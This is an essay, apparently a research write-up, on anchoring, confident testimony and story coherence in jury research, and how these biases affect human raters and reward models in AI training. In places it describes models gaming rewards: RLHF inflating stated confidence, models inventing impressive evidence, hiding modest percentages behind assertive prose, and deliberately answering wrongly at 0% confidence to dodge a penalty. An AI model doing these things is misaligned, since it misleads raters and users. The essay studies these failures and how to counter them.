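*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 29 studies with 8,549 people, about a quarter of them legal professionals. The effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. It was 0.58 in studies comparing an anchor with no anchor, and 0.91 in studies comparing a high anchor with a low one. If awards followed a normal curve, which they seldom do, the average award made with an anchor would exceed 72% of those made without one, and the average award made with a high anchor would exceed 82% of those made with a low one. Bystranowski and colleagues suspect that people in control groups supply their own anchors, which would spread out their answers and make the measured effect smaller.

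Expertise offered little protection against anchoring. In studies with a control group, the effect size (d) was 0.49 for professionals and 0.64 for lay people, a difference that chance could explain. In experiments by Englich and colleagues, whose participants included professional judges, sentences moved towards a prosecutor's demand even when participants knew the demand was random.

These averages are probably too high. Large effects are easier to publish than small ones, and the published studies showed the lopsided pattern that this selection produces. A standard correction, which fills in studies that seem to be missing, added 14 effects to each group and lowered the average d to 0.40 and 0.62. Such corrections are unreliable when the true effect varies between studies, as it surely does here.

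*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results from all fields, found an effect of 0.825 on a nearly identical measure, g. It describes publication bias as extensive but the effect as still large after correction. An earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, reported that correction made only a small difference. Nobody seriously doubts that anchoring exists, but a developer who needs to know how large it is in a particular task would have to measure it.

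*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also found weak effects or none for incidental numbers, which people see but have no reason to consider. Replication Index, a website about the reliability of psychological research, concluded that the published evidence for these effects cannot be taken at face value. The numbers from Bahník's slot machine were random but not incidental, because his participants had to compare each one with an object. The item number at the top of a rater's screen should therefore have little effect on the rater's scores, but a suggested score that the rater has to accept or reject could have a large one.

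### Demands for damages and the defence's reply

Jurors have to decide whether to grant a demand for damages, so it is the opposite of an incidental anchor. In *The More You Ask For, the More You Get* (1996), Chapman and Bornstein varied the sum a plaintiff requested in a personal injury case. Bystranowski and colleagues list three comparisons from this experiment, each between the lowest demand and a higher one. As the higher demand grew, the effect size d rose from 1.23 to 1.94 and then to 2.47. Each comparison included only 11 to 14 people, so these figures are very imprecise. More usefully, larger demands raised awards without changing how severely the mock jurors thought the plaintiff had suffered. Scale distortion predicts this result, so the anchor may affect the number more than the belief behind it, at least for damages.

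Some lawyers fear they will lose the jury's trust if they demand an outrageous sum. Plaintiff Magazine's *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award* cites an experiment by Marti and Wissler in which mock jurors awarded more after a demand for $15 million than after one for $1.5 million. The jurors reacted badly to a demand for $25 million. Chapman and Bornstein found no such reversal, even with extremely high demands.

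*Countering the Plaintiff's Anchor* (Campbell, Chao and colleagues, 2016) measured how an excessive demand hurts the plaintiff and tested how the defence can respond. Mock jurors watched or read one of six versions of a shortened medical malpractice trial, in which the plaintiff demanded either $250,000 or $5 million for harms such as pain and suffering. The defence either proposed $50,000 in case the jurors decided to award anything, ignored the plaintiff's figure, or attacked it as outrageous and used it to question the whole case.

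The higher demand did make jurors slightly less willing to find the defendant liable. But what a case is worth to a plaintiff is

expected award = probability of winning × average award if the plaintiff wins,

and the larger awards far outweighed the lost verdicts. If the probability of winning fell from 50% to 45%, for instance, an award only 11% higher would make up for it. None of the three replies was an effective antidote to the $5 million demand, although the choice of reply made some difference when the plaintiff had asked for $250,000. Defence lawyers often avoid naming a lower sum because they think it concedes liability. Campbell and colleagues found no such penalty, so a counter-anchor costs the defence little even if it achieves little.

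Other evidence on counter-anchors is mixed. In the studies with a control group that Bystranowski and colleagues pooled, an anchor's effect was d = 0.63 on its own and 0.40 when a second number opposed it. In the studies that compared high with low anchors, the effect was larger with a counter-anchor (1.18) than without one (0.84). Few studies had tested a counter-anchor.

*Combined anchoring* (2021) tested whether the order of sentencing recommendations matters. In criminal trials the prosecution recommends a sentence before the defence does, which some scholars had thought unfair. The experiment gave 475 German law students both recommendations in varying order. Both influenced the students' sentences, but the order made no difference. The data best fit the explanation that each recommendation influenced different students. The average sentence can therefore look like a sensible compromise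 even though few students compromised. If raters behave the same way, showing them a second, opposing estimate would turn a shared bias into disagreement, and their average would be right only if the effects of the two estimates happened to balance.

### Guidance that gives the scale meaning

If jurors struggle mainly to turn a sense of severity into dollars, telling them what the amounts mean should help. The trial consultant David Ball teaches plaintiffs' lawyers to do this. They describe how bad an injury is, how long it will last and how much it interferes with ordinary life, then place it on a scale from low to high. Where the law allows, they also attach a sum to a step on the scale.

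In *Guiding Jurors’ Damage Award Decisions*, Hans, Reed and colleagues tested this advice on 197 students, 476 online workers and another 391 students. The plaintiff in their case had suffered either a mild or a severe concussion. Different groups heard a scale in words, a scale in dollars, both or neither.

Even without guidance, the mock jurors awarded more for the severe injury. Dollar guidance made awards for severe injuries less variable in all three experiments, and participants found it helpful, particularly when it combined words and numbers. But it did not make awards follow severity any more closely. Previous experiments by the same group, which used numbers that people could relate to something familiar, had improved both agreement and sensitivity.

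Agreement alone can be misleading here because the plaintiff's lawyer supplied the scale, and its dollar figures are anchors too. Even legal caps on damages, which are meant to restrain awards, can act as anchors. Similarly, if a developer attaches an example to each point of a five-point rating scale, raters will probably agree more, but they may not get better at telling good answers from bad ones.

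### What cancels in a pairwise comparison

Comparing two answers removes the effect of an anchor that makes a rater add the same amount c to both scores, because c cancels out of r_A − r_B, just as general doubt does. But if only answer A carries the anchor, the difference becomes r_A − r_B + c, which gives A an advantage unrelated to its quality.

The adjustment account gives a slightly different result. On this account a rater ends up somewhere between their own assessment q and the anchor a:

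judged score = (1 − w)q + w × a,

where w is 0 for a rater who ignores the anchor and 1 for a rater who copies it. If both answers carry the same anchor with the same weight, the difference between them is

(1 − w)(q_A − q_B).

The anchor's value has disappeared. The better answer still leads, but by less, so raters choose it less reliably. If only A carries the anchor, the difference is

(q_A − q_B) + w(a − q_A),

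and a high enough anchor reverses the order. Suppose that A deserves 4 and B deserves 5, that the anchor is 10, and that w is 0.25.

| Where the anchor appears | Judged score of A | Judged score of B | Raters who prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 4.00 | 5.00 | 27% |
| With both answers | 5.50 | 6.25 | 32% |
| With A only | 5.50 | 5.00 | 62% |

A shared anchor also cancels out only if the rater gives it equal weight in judging both answers. The metastudy found that people who knew more about a subject were less anchored. If a rater understands B well and A poorly, w might be 0.1 for B and 0.4 for A. The shared anchor of 10 then raises B only to 5.5 but A to 6.4, and the rater picks A, the worse answer, 71% of the time. A high number shown beside both answers can thus favour the one the rater is less able to check.

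Another exception arises when the answers are numbers. Suppose the right figure is 100, one answer gives 100, the other gives 150, and the user's question mentions 200. If the 200 shifts a rater's own estimate from 100 to 130, the wrong answer is now closer to that estimate. This happens only if the anchor changes what the rater believes, because a change only in how the rater uses a scale would leave the estimate at 100.

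One experiment by Röseler and colleagues comes close to testing this. They showed 60 people a jumble of the letters b and d for two seconds, sometimes with a hint such as that there were more than 15 b's. Participants then chose between the true number of b's and a wrong number, which was closer to the hint whenever there was one. The hints had no detectable effect on their choices. But the researchers had planned for 100 participants, and a sample of 60 could easily miss a moderate effect.

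### Suggested labels and stated figures

When an AI system fills in labels for people to review, each suggestion applies to a single item, so its effect doesn't cancel out. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 annotators, people hired to label data. In the main experiment, annotators assigned themes to 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

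Without suggestions, a majority of annotators agreed with 40% of the labels GPT-4 proposed. When other annotators saw GPT-4's labels, a majority accepted 81–87% of them. In the strongest version of the interface, which highlighted the suggestions in advance, all five annotators endorsed 38% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 8% without suggestions. Annotators did not work faster with suggestions, but in most versions they felt more confident. The number of excerpts labelled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

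The suggestions may have taught the annotators how to apply the themes, which were open to interpretation, so this result doesn't prove that the annotators got worse. But it does undermine using such labels to grade the model that suggested them. With the same labels, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against unaided annotators and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and superfluous labels. An interface that preselected an AI judge's choice would probably inflate agreement between raters and the judge in the same way.

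*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with known answers. The 2,784 participants looked at tables from company reports, together with a statement of a firm's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", which the researchers had actually written. Participants rejected 82% of figures with garbled digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke one of the definitions printed below the table.

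The most dangerous number in an answer may be one that appears in the source but doesn't answer the question. Every participant saw a suggested figure, so the experiment can't separate the figure's influence from the difficulty of checking it. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help, which agrees with the metastudy's finding that incentives hardly reduce anchoring. One version of the form required participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and those participants rejected fewer figures. Raters have a reason to agree with a suggestion when only disagreeing requires extra work.

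### Earlier items and the order of answers

An answer that a rater saw a minute ago can also serve as a reference point, but the evidence is weaker. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures all correct or all wrong, and found no lasting effect on the next seven judgements. In Bahník's experiment, a person's previous estimate had only a small and unreliable influence on the next one.

When earlier items do matter, they may push later judgements away instead of pulling them closer. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an annotator who noticed giving texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row. Röseler and colleagues saw a similar reversal when people estimated distances on a slider that displayed the anchor. Raising the anchor by 100 kilometres lowered estimates by about 56 kilometres. The effect's direction may therefore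 depend on something as minor as the response format.

Annotators also change over longer periods. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled tweets in batches. Their runs of identical labels grew longer, and the typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9. Habit, greater skill or a change in the tweets could explain this.

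Developers can limit the damage by randomising the order of items and repeating some without notice. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a figure of speech in research papers, did both. Its two annotators gave 61 and 67 of 80 repeated items the same label as before. One of them marked more passages as annoying in the second batch than in the first, but because the order was random, this drift affected the groups of papers being compared evenly. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) offers a more elaborate solution, a statistical model in which each rating may depend on the item before it.

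This kind of drift affects both answers in a pairwise comparison, so it largely cancels. It doesn't cancel if a developer compares answers by subtracting scores collected on different days.

Comparing two answers introduces its own order effect, because one answer has to come first. If the first position has an advantage o, the rater acts on a difference of r_A − r_B + o when A comes first and r_A − r_B − o when A comes second. Averaging the two differences removes o.

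For human raters, o seems to be small. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of human comparisons, the second answer had an advantage of 5.1%. Part of this may be because stronger models wrote more of the second answers. If two answers are equally good, a gap of that size corresponds to a lead of only about 0.1 in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Some AI judges are far more sensitive to order. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 17. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that position alone decided a median of 40% of items across its test runs. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an automatic evaluator whose apparent accuracy was 94.9% when the preferred reply always came first and 19.2% when the replies were swapped.

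Randomizing the order of the answers keeps position from systematically favoring either one, but a large order effect still weakens the signal. If A leads by 1 and the order effect o is 1, A wins 88% of comparisons when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 69%, compared with 73% if order had no effect. When o is 0.1, the average falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

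## How confident wording gains credibility

Unlike an anchor, confident wording gives listeners a reason to believe a claim, because people who are sure of something tend to be right more often than people who are guessing. Listeners go wrong when they give confidence more weight than it deserves, or when a speaker's confidence no longer depends on what the speaker knows. Research on eyewitnesses is useful for studying both errors because an experimenter who staged the crime knows who did it and can check a witness's account in a way that a jury can't.

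### Sure witnesses and mock jurors

In the 1980s Brian Cutler, Steven Penrod and Hedy Dexter tested which features of an eyewitness identification jurors take into account. *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking* (Penrod and Cutler, 1989) describes an experiment in which 321 students and 129 experienced or eligible jurors watched a 45-minute video of a trial for armed robbery. The case depended on a shop clerk who had picked the defendant from a lineup, in which the police place a suspect among other people. The researchers varied ten features of the testimony. For example, the robber had either worn a cap over his hair or been bareheaded, and the clerk had seen the lineup either two or fourteen days after the crime. She also said she was either 80% or 100% confident that she had picked the right man.

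Only the eyewitness's confidence had a reliable effect on the verdicts of the whole group. When she was completely sure, 51% of the mock jurors convicted, compared with 37% when she was 80% sure. That difference is 0.57 in the units of the Bradley–Terry formula, which happens to be close to the 0.5 assumed earlier for a confident tone. The experienced jurors also trusted the identification more when the robber had brandished a gun, although witnesses tend to remember a face less well when they see a weapon.

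The mock jurors recalled the conditions of the crime with over 90% accuracy, and both lawyers had stressed them in their closing speeches. Perhaps the jurors trusted the clerk to account for these conditions in her confidence, since she knew how good her view had been. Penrod and Cutler tested this by asking how likely an average person would be to make a correct identification in the same circumstances. The clerk's confidence no longer affected the answers, and the circumstances didn't affect them either.

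With 450 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a feature that shifted convictions by five points, so the other features may have had small effects. Still, participants clearly relied on confidence more than they should have, since its average correlation with accuracy in 35 earlier tests was only 0.25.

### Confidence before and after feedback

Because of that weak correlation, several American courts concluded that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that the courts were wrong, partly because a correlation is the wrong measure. Suppose half of all witnesses say they are 70% sure and are right 70% of the time, while the other half say 80% and are right 80% of the time. These witnesses are perfectly calibrated, yet the correlation between their confidence and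 accuracy is only 0.12, because they hardly differ in how sure they are. A jury needs to know how often witnesses with a given level of confidence are right, which the correlation does not measure.

Wixted and Wells compared witnesses' confidence with their accuracy in 15 experiments that used fair lineups and recorded confidence soon after the witness chose. Witnesses who picked the suspect with 0–20% confidence were right 64% of the time, compared with 97% for those with 90–100% confidence. These figures leave out witnesses who picked a filler, a person in the lineup whom the police know to be innocent. They also depend on the share of lineups that contain the culprit, which experimenters set but police can't know.

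The result holds only for a properly run identification. Wixted and Wells list five conditions:

- The lineup contains a single suspect.
- The suspect doesn't stand out from the fillers.
- The witness hears beforehand that the culprit may be absent.
- The officer in charge doesn't know which person is the suspect.
- The witness states a level of confidence immediately.

Confident witnesses are less accurate when a lineup is biased against the suspect. In one experiment, witnesses who gave the highest of seven confidence ratings were right 100% of the time with fair lineups and 80% of the time with biased ones.

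A remark after the identification, such as "Good, you identified the suspect", raises a mistaken witness's confidence by about one standard deviation. It affects accurate witnesses less, so it narrows the gap in confidence between the two groups. Witnesses then misremember how sure they were at the start, and those who deny that the remark influenced them are influenced just as much. Preparing for cross-examination can also inflate confidence.

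Jennifer Thompson's confident testimony helped convict Ronald Cotton in 1985. When she first picked him out from a set of photographs, she hesitated for nearly five minutes before saying, "I think this is the guy." She became certain after encouragement from the police. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000 Thompson wrote that she had been completely confident when she first picked him out. In most cases where DNA tests exonerated someone who had been mistakenly identified, the witness also had low confidence at first and high confidence in court.

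This revision doesn't justify the decision of the mock jurors in the robbery trial to rely on the clerk's confidence. She stated it from the witness stand, where confidence deserves the least trust.

Thompson wasn't lying. Confidence can become a poorer guide to accuracy without anyone meaning to deceive, if something other than knowledge starts to produce it. An officer who praises a witness for choosing the suspect can make the witness more confident without knowing whether the suspect is guilty. A reward model that favours confident wording similarly encourages it whether or not the answer is right. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a comparable loss. Before the later stages of training, the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers on a multiple-choice test closely matched how often they were right, but the match was worse afterwards. These were internal probabilities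 rather than expressions of confidence in words, but the earlier measurement was more trustworthy, as it is with witnesses.

### What happens when a confident witness is wrong

People don't always trust confidence. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, tested how an error affects a witness's credibility. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes their first experiment, in which 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a campus theft. A key witness was either certain of his testimony or admitted he was unsure. In half of the versions, he turned out to be wrong by an hour and a half about when the thief left the room.

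Students found the certain witness more credible than the uncertain one when the testimony did not contain the error, but less credible when it did. The uncertain witness who made the error was as likely to lead to a guilty verdict as the certain witness who did not.

In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from two witnesses. One witness was sure of everything, and the other was unsure only about what she had been doing earlier that day. Participants believed the surer witness more until they learned that both witnesses were wrong about that detail and right about the weather. According to Jarrett, they then believed the less sure witness more, whereas Lebensfeld (2022), in *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses Are Poorly Calibrated*, reports that the two ended up about equally credible. In both reports, the surer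 witness lost her advantage because of a detail that had nothing to do with the accident.

*The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008) tested whether participants simply preferred modest witnesses once errors came to light. The study added a less confident witness who was sure of the detail she got wrong and unsure of the one she got right. Participants favoured witnesses who had been unsure of the details they got wrong, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed. In another experiment, the surer witness named the wrong passenger, and participants then learned that the passenger had an identical twin. Her credibility recovered, because anyone could have made that mistake.

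*Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) confirmed this and also found that a confident speaker who is right by luck loses trust when listeners discover how weak the evidence was. So people judge whether the confidence was justified when the speaker expressed it, and they use the outcome as a clue.

Tenney later called the starting point a presumption of calibration, meaning that people assume a speaker knows what she does and doesn't know until they have evidence to the contrary (*The Social Consequences of Self Knowledge*). To revise that assumption, a listener has to learn how sure the speaker was of an earlier claim and whether it was true, and recognise that the same speaker is talking now. The listener also needs spare attention. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults who had to do a second task at the same time used this information less, and children of five and six didn't use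 it at all.

Listeners who do learn of an error may draw too much from it. Cutler and Penrod (1995), in *Mistaken identification*, discuss an experiment in which lawyers exposed witnesses' poor memory for minor details. Mock jurors believed those witnesses less, although witnesses with poor memory for such details were slightly more likely to have identified the right person. Lebensfeld and Smalarz found that people who learned of bad lighting or a distant view believed highly confident witnesses less, and no more than moderately confident ones. Lebensfeld suspected that people considered such witnesses badly calibrated, but her test didn't support this explanation, possibly because it had failed to change how well calibrated the witnesses seemed.

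Cutler and Penrod averaged the results of seven experiments with mock jurors. Without an eyewitness, 29% of the jurors convicted, compared with 53% when there was an eyewitness and 32% when the defence had discredited the eyewitness, for example by showing that he had poor sight and wasn't wearing his glasses. In the one experiment that directly compared discredited witnesses who did and didn't repeat their identification, repeating it did not raise convictions.

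### When checking costs something

In the Tenney experiments, the researchers pointed out the error to participants. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested what happens when people have to find it themselves. Participants guessed strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. An advisor, who had supposedly seen the whole body, then named a ten-pound range and said how sure he was, and participants could revise their guesses. Confident advisors were about 95% sure on average and hesitant ones about 30%. Across five photographs, half the advisors in each group were always right and the other half were always wrong.

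Sah and colleagues measured persuasion as the share of the distance to the advice that a participant moved:

persuasion = |final guess − first guess| / |advice − first guess|.

A value of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means the participant adopted it. The second study had 377 participants. Some learned after each guess how accurate the advisor had been, some could trade a lottery ticket for this information, and the rest never learned it.

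| Information about the advisor's accuracy | Persuasion by confident advisors | Persuasion by hesitant advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When people had free information, accuracy mattered instead of confidence, and the difference in persuasiveness between confident and hesitant advisors was small enough to be chance. When people had no information, confidence persuaded them equally well whether the advisor was right or wrong.

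The middle row is closest to a rater's situation, because a rater can usually check a claim but loses time by doing so. Of the people with a confident advisor, 35% ever paid for a check, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one. Confidence therefore makes an error less likely to be caught, because people find the claim more believable and are less inclined to check it.

In the first study, even when information was free, participants rated an overconfident advisor lower but did not reliably follow his advice any less. They gave the confident advisor who had been wrong five times in a row 2.2 out of 5, and the hesitant one with the same record 2.8. It isn't clear whether a rater's choice between two answers is more like rating an advisor or following his advice.

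### Assertive answers and the people who rate them

Confident wording also misleads people who rate AI answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write answers that differed in assertiveness, and found that raters missed more factual errors when the answer sounded confident. This is worse than raters simply liking a confident style, because a developer who asks them to count errors separately will still get a count influenced by style. The paper also offers preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes answers more assertive.

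*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined preference datasets of the kind reward models learn from and found that people disfavoured texts that expressed uncertainty. The chatbots of the time seldom expressed doubt unprompted, and when they were prompted to state their confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so that error rate is out of date. The raters' reactions are less likely to have changed, since they match what jury researchers found decades earlier.

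Reward models learn the preference for confident wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, whatever their quality. RLHF then led models to overstate their confidence in words. No person reads the answers during this training, so nobody can become suspicious after a series of wrong ones. The reward model scores each answer separately, with the same bias.

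*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) studied readers instead of raters. People who saw a model's usual explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. They trusted longer explanations more, even though these were no more accurate, and this effect also matters for reward models. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. As in the work on lineups, people can make good use of confidence if it reflects how likely the source is to be right, so teaching raters to ignore it would discard useful information.

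### Showing raters a record

The jury experiments suggest that it would help to give raters the evidence about calibration that Tenney's participants had. Raters normally judge anonymous answers and never learn whether the confident one was right. Even if they did, they couldn't tell which of the next two answers came from the same model. They therefore keep presuming that confidence is calibrated, as they would with a new witness, and an overconfident model gains credibility from its confident answers without losing any for its errors.

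A developer could label each answer with how often its source is right when it sounds certain and how often when it hedges, measured on questions with known answers. A record of overall accuracy often won't help, because both answers may come from the same model, and distrust of that model, like general doubt, then lowers the credibility of both equally. A rater would have little reason to prefer the certain answer if the model were right 62% of the time when it sounded certain and 58% when it hedged, but preferring it would be sensible if the figures were 90% and 40%.

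Such a record goes out of date quickly, because each round of training changes the model and may change how reliable its confident statements are. A good record could also discourage people from checking the model's answers, as the confident advisors did.

Telling raters about errors found in an answer avoids some of these problems. A long answer makes many claims, and software or a specialist can check a few of them before the rater sees it. The rater might then read that the answer stated five facts without reservation and that two were false. This method resembles Tenney's second experiment, in which each witness's testimony contained the material for judging her, and it works even if the source is anonymous. But the checked claims need to resemble the ones that matter. Wrong dates may be as poor a guide to an answer's central argument as a witness's memory for minor details is to her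 memory for a face.

Raters might also excuse an error that seems to rest on good evidence, as participants did when they heard about the twin. That is fair in court, but in training it would encourage models to supply impressive evidence for whatever they assert. Wen and colleagues' reading models had already learned to invent such evidence.

### Scoring confidence against known answers

Developers don't have to rely on raters to punish overconfidence. They can ask a model to state the probability that its answer is right, compare this with the truth on questions whose answers they know, and put the result into the reward. Let c be the stated confidence, between 0 and 1, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The quadratic or Brier rule, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts, sets

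penalty = (c − y)².

Someone who is 95% confident and right loses 0.0025. Someone who is 95% confident and wrong loses 0.9025, so a bold error costs far more than a bold success saves. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on c, and the first is smallest when c equals p, so the best strategy is to report confidence honestly. A scoring rule with this property is called "proper".

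Used alone, the rule has a loophole. A model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and pay no penalty. Adding a point for a right answer closes it:

reward = y − (c − y)².

When a model states its confidence honestly, its average reward is p², where p is its chance of answering correctly, so it gains by being right more often as well as by being candid. A model with a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half answers 60% correctly overall.

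| What the model does | Average penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Claims 95% confidence every time | 0.3625 | 0.2375 |
| Claims 60% confidence every time | 0.2400 | 0.3600 |
| Claims 90% on the easy half and 30% on the hard half | 0.1500 | 0.4500 |
| Gives wrong answers on purpose and claims 0% | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

The second policy is perfectly calibrated but of little use to a reader, because it states the same confidence for every answer. The third earns more because its stated confidence separates good answers from bad ones. A developer who measured only calibration would see no difference between them.

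Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained language models with a reward of this form. Calibration improved without loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions not covered in training. Ordinary training on correctness alone made calibration worse, because it rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer.

Combining the rule with a reward model is harder, because the reward model will still pay for confident wording. Suppose it adds b × c to the reward, and the developer multiplies the scoring rule by a weight λ. The total is highest when

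c = p + b / (2λ),

up to the maximum of 1. If b is 0.5 and λ is 1, the model does best by overstating its confidence by 25 percentage points, so that an answer with a 60% chance of being right comes with a claim of 85%. Raising λ to 5 reduces the overstatement to 5 points. The scoring rule outweighs the raters' preference but never quite removes it, so reducing b is worthwhile too.

A model might also learn to write assertively and put a modest percentage at the end, where readers may overlook it. To prevent this, the developer has to score how confident the prose sounds, for instance by asking people who can't see the percentage. The need for known answers limits this training more, because requests for advice seldom have them. A developer can only train candour on questions that do and hope that it carries over.

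## How a coherent story strengthens a case

An answer can persuade without sounding confident if its parts fit together. Evidence at a trial seldom fits together, because each witness saw only a fragment, the witnesses testify in an order that suits the lawyers, and perhaps nobody saw the crucial moment. In the 1980s the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors turn this material into a story, and that the verdict depends more on the story than on the separate pieces of evidence. If so, a lawyer who makes one story easy to build gains an advantage without adding any evidence.

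### From evidence to verdict

Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, divide a juror's decision into three stages. In the first, the juror builds a story from the testimony, knowledge of similar events and expectations about what a story contains: something that sets events in motion, someone who forms a goal and acts on it, and the consequences. Where the testimony leaves a gap, the juror infers what is missing, often a motive.

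The juror also has to learn what the possible verdicts mean, usually from the judge's instructions at the end of the trial. Pennington and Hastie think jurors remember each verdict as a list of features, such as the culprit's identity, state of mind and circumstances. In the last stage, the juror looks for the verdict that best matches the story. For a plea of self-defence, this can mean deciding whether a man who was "pinned against a wall" was "unable to escape". If the story lacks a feature that a guilty verdict requires, the juror should acquit.

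The pair first interviewed mock jurors from real jury pools, for *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (1986). Jurors who reached different verdicts had built different stories but understood the verdict options in much the same way, so their disagreements came from the first stage, building the story.

### What makes a story acceptable

A juror may build several stories and has to choose one. Hastie and Pennington, in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, define the principles that govern this choice:

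- Coverage is the extent to which the story explains the evidence.
- Coherence has three components. A consistent story contradicts neither itself nor evidence that the juror believes. A plausible story matches what the juror knows about how things usually happen. A complete story has all its expected parts, including motives that connect one event to the next.
- Uniqueness means that no other coherent story is available.

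Coverage and coherence determine whether the juror accepts a story, and how confidently. If the story is not unique, confidence should be lower, because a second coherent story gives the juror a reason to doubt the first.

Plausibility depends on the listener as well as the story. At the trial of O.J. Simpson, the former football star acquitted of two murders in 1995, the defence suggested that a racist detective had planted evidence. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) attributes the racial divide in reactions to the verdict partly to experience. African Americans knew of many more cases of police misconduct, so they found the defence's story easier to construct and believe.

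None of these principles directly measures how reliable the sources are. According to Hastie and Pennington's *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, jurors who hear a consistent and plausible story give too little weight to the credibility of the witnesses and the strength of the inferences behind it.

### The order experiment

Pennington and Hastie also gave mock jurors a surprise memory test after the verdict, as OnFiction's *juries and stories* (2011) recounts. The jurors had read 119 statements from a murder case. Those who voted guilty remembered more statements from the prosecution's story. They also "recognised" more statements that followed from that story but which they had never read. Those who voted not guilty made the corresponding mistakes in favour of the defence.

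This showed that people build stories without prompting, but not that the stories cause the verdicts. A juror might decide first and then build a story to justify the decision. To rule this out, Pennington and Hastie had to make one story easier to build and see whether the verdicts changed.

They had 130 students listen to a recorded summary of the same case, with 50 sentences for the prosecution followed by 50 for the defence. Each side's sentences came either in story order, which followed the events as they had supposedly happened, or in witness order, which followed the testimony at the original trial. The students then chose between murder and not guilty by reason of self-defence. The table shows how many chose murder.

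| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All four groups received the same evidence, yet the conviction rate ranged from 31% to 78%. Students also rated a side's case as stronger when its evidence came in story order, and their rating of one side depended partly on how the other side presented its evidence.

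On the log-odds scale used for Bradley–Terry scores, story order helped the prosecution by about 0.95 and the defence by about 1.1, averaged over the two versions of the opposing case. Both effects are well above the 0.57 difference between the completely sure shop clerk and the 80% sure one. When both sides had story order, the two effects nearly cancelled, and the conviction rate differed by only four percentage points from the rate when neither side had it.

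With about 32 students in each group, every percentage in the table has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way. The experiment also used only one case, which was close enough for either verdict to be reasonable, and order would probably matter less if the evidence pointed clearly one way. People may also just follow well-organised material better, which would be a simpler explanation than the story model.

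Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident than the others, whichever verdict they chose. This fits the theory badly, because two coherent stories should leave jurors less certain, and Pennington and Hastie admit they had not predicted it. People may feel sure because the material was easy to follow, even when it supports two incompatible conclusions.

### Later tests and a rival theory

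Hastie's review describes later findings. Mock jurors were more likely to reach the verdict that fitted a story if the lawyer had outlined that story in the opening statement. In experiments by McKenzie, Lee and Chen, a weak defence story led to more guilty verdicts than no defence story at all. Hastie and his colleagues also asked 20 students to think aloud about whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a narrative, and only one fully considered every legal element in the judge's instructions.

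Pennington and Hastie worked mostly with ordinary criminal cases and did not test extremely violent or politically charged ones. The legal scholar Lisa Kern Griffin considers their model incomplete. In *Narrative, Truth, and Trial* (2013), she argues that jurors combine stories with more analytical ways of weighing evidence, which gives courts an opportunity to encourage the analytical ones.

Coherence-based reasoning, a rival theory, places less emphasis on narrative. In *A Third View of the Black Box*, Simon (2004) argues that the evidence pushes a juror towards a conclusion, and the emerging conclusion in turn changes how the juror sees the evidence. Facts that support it come to look stronger and contrary facts weaker, until a mixed case seems one-sided. Holyoak and Simon (1999) explained such shifts with a network of beliefs that support or conflict with one another and settle into one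 coherent reading of ambiguous material.

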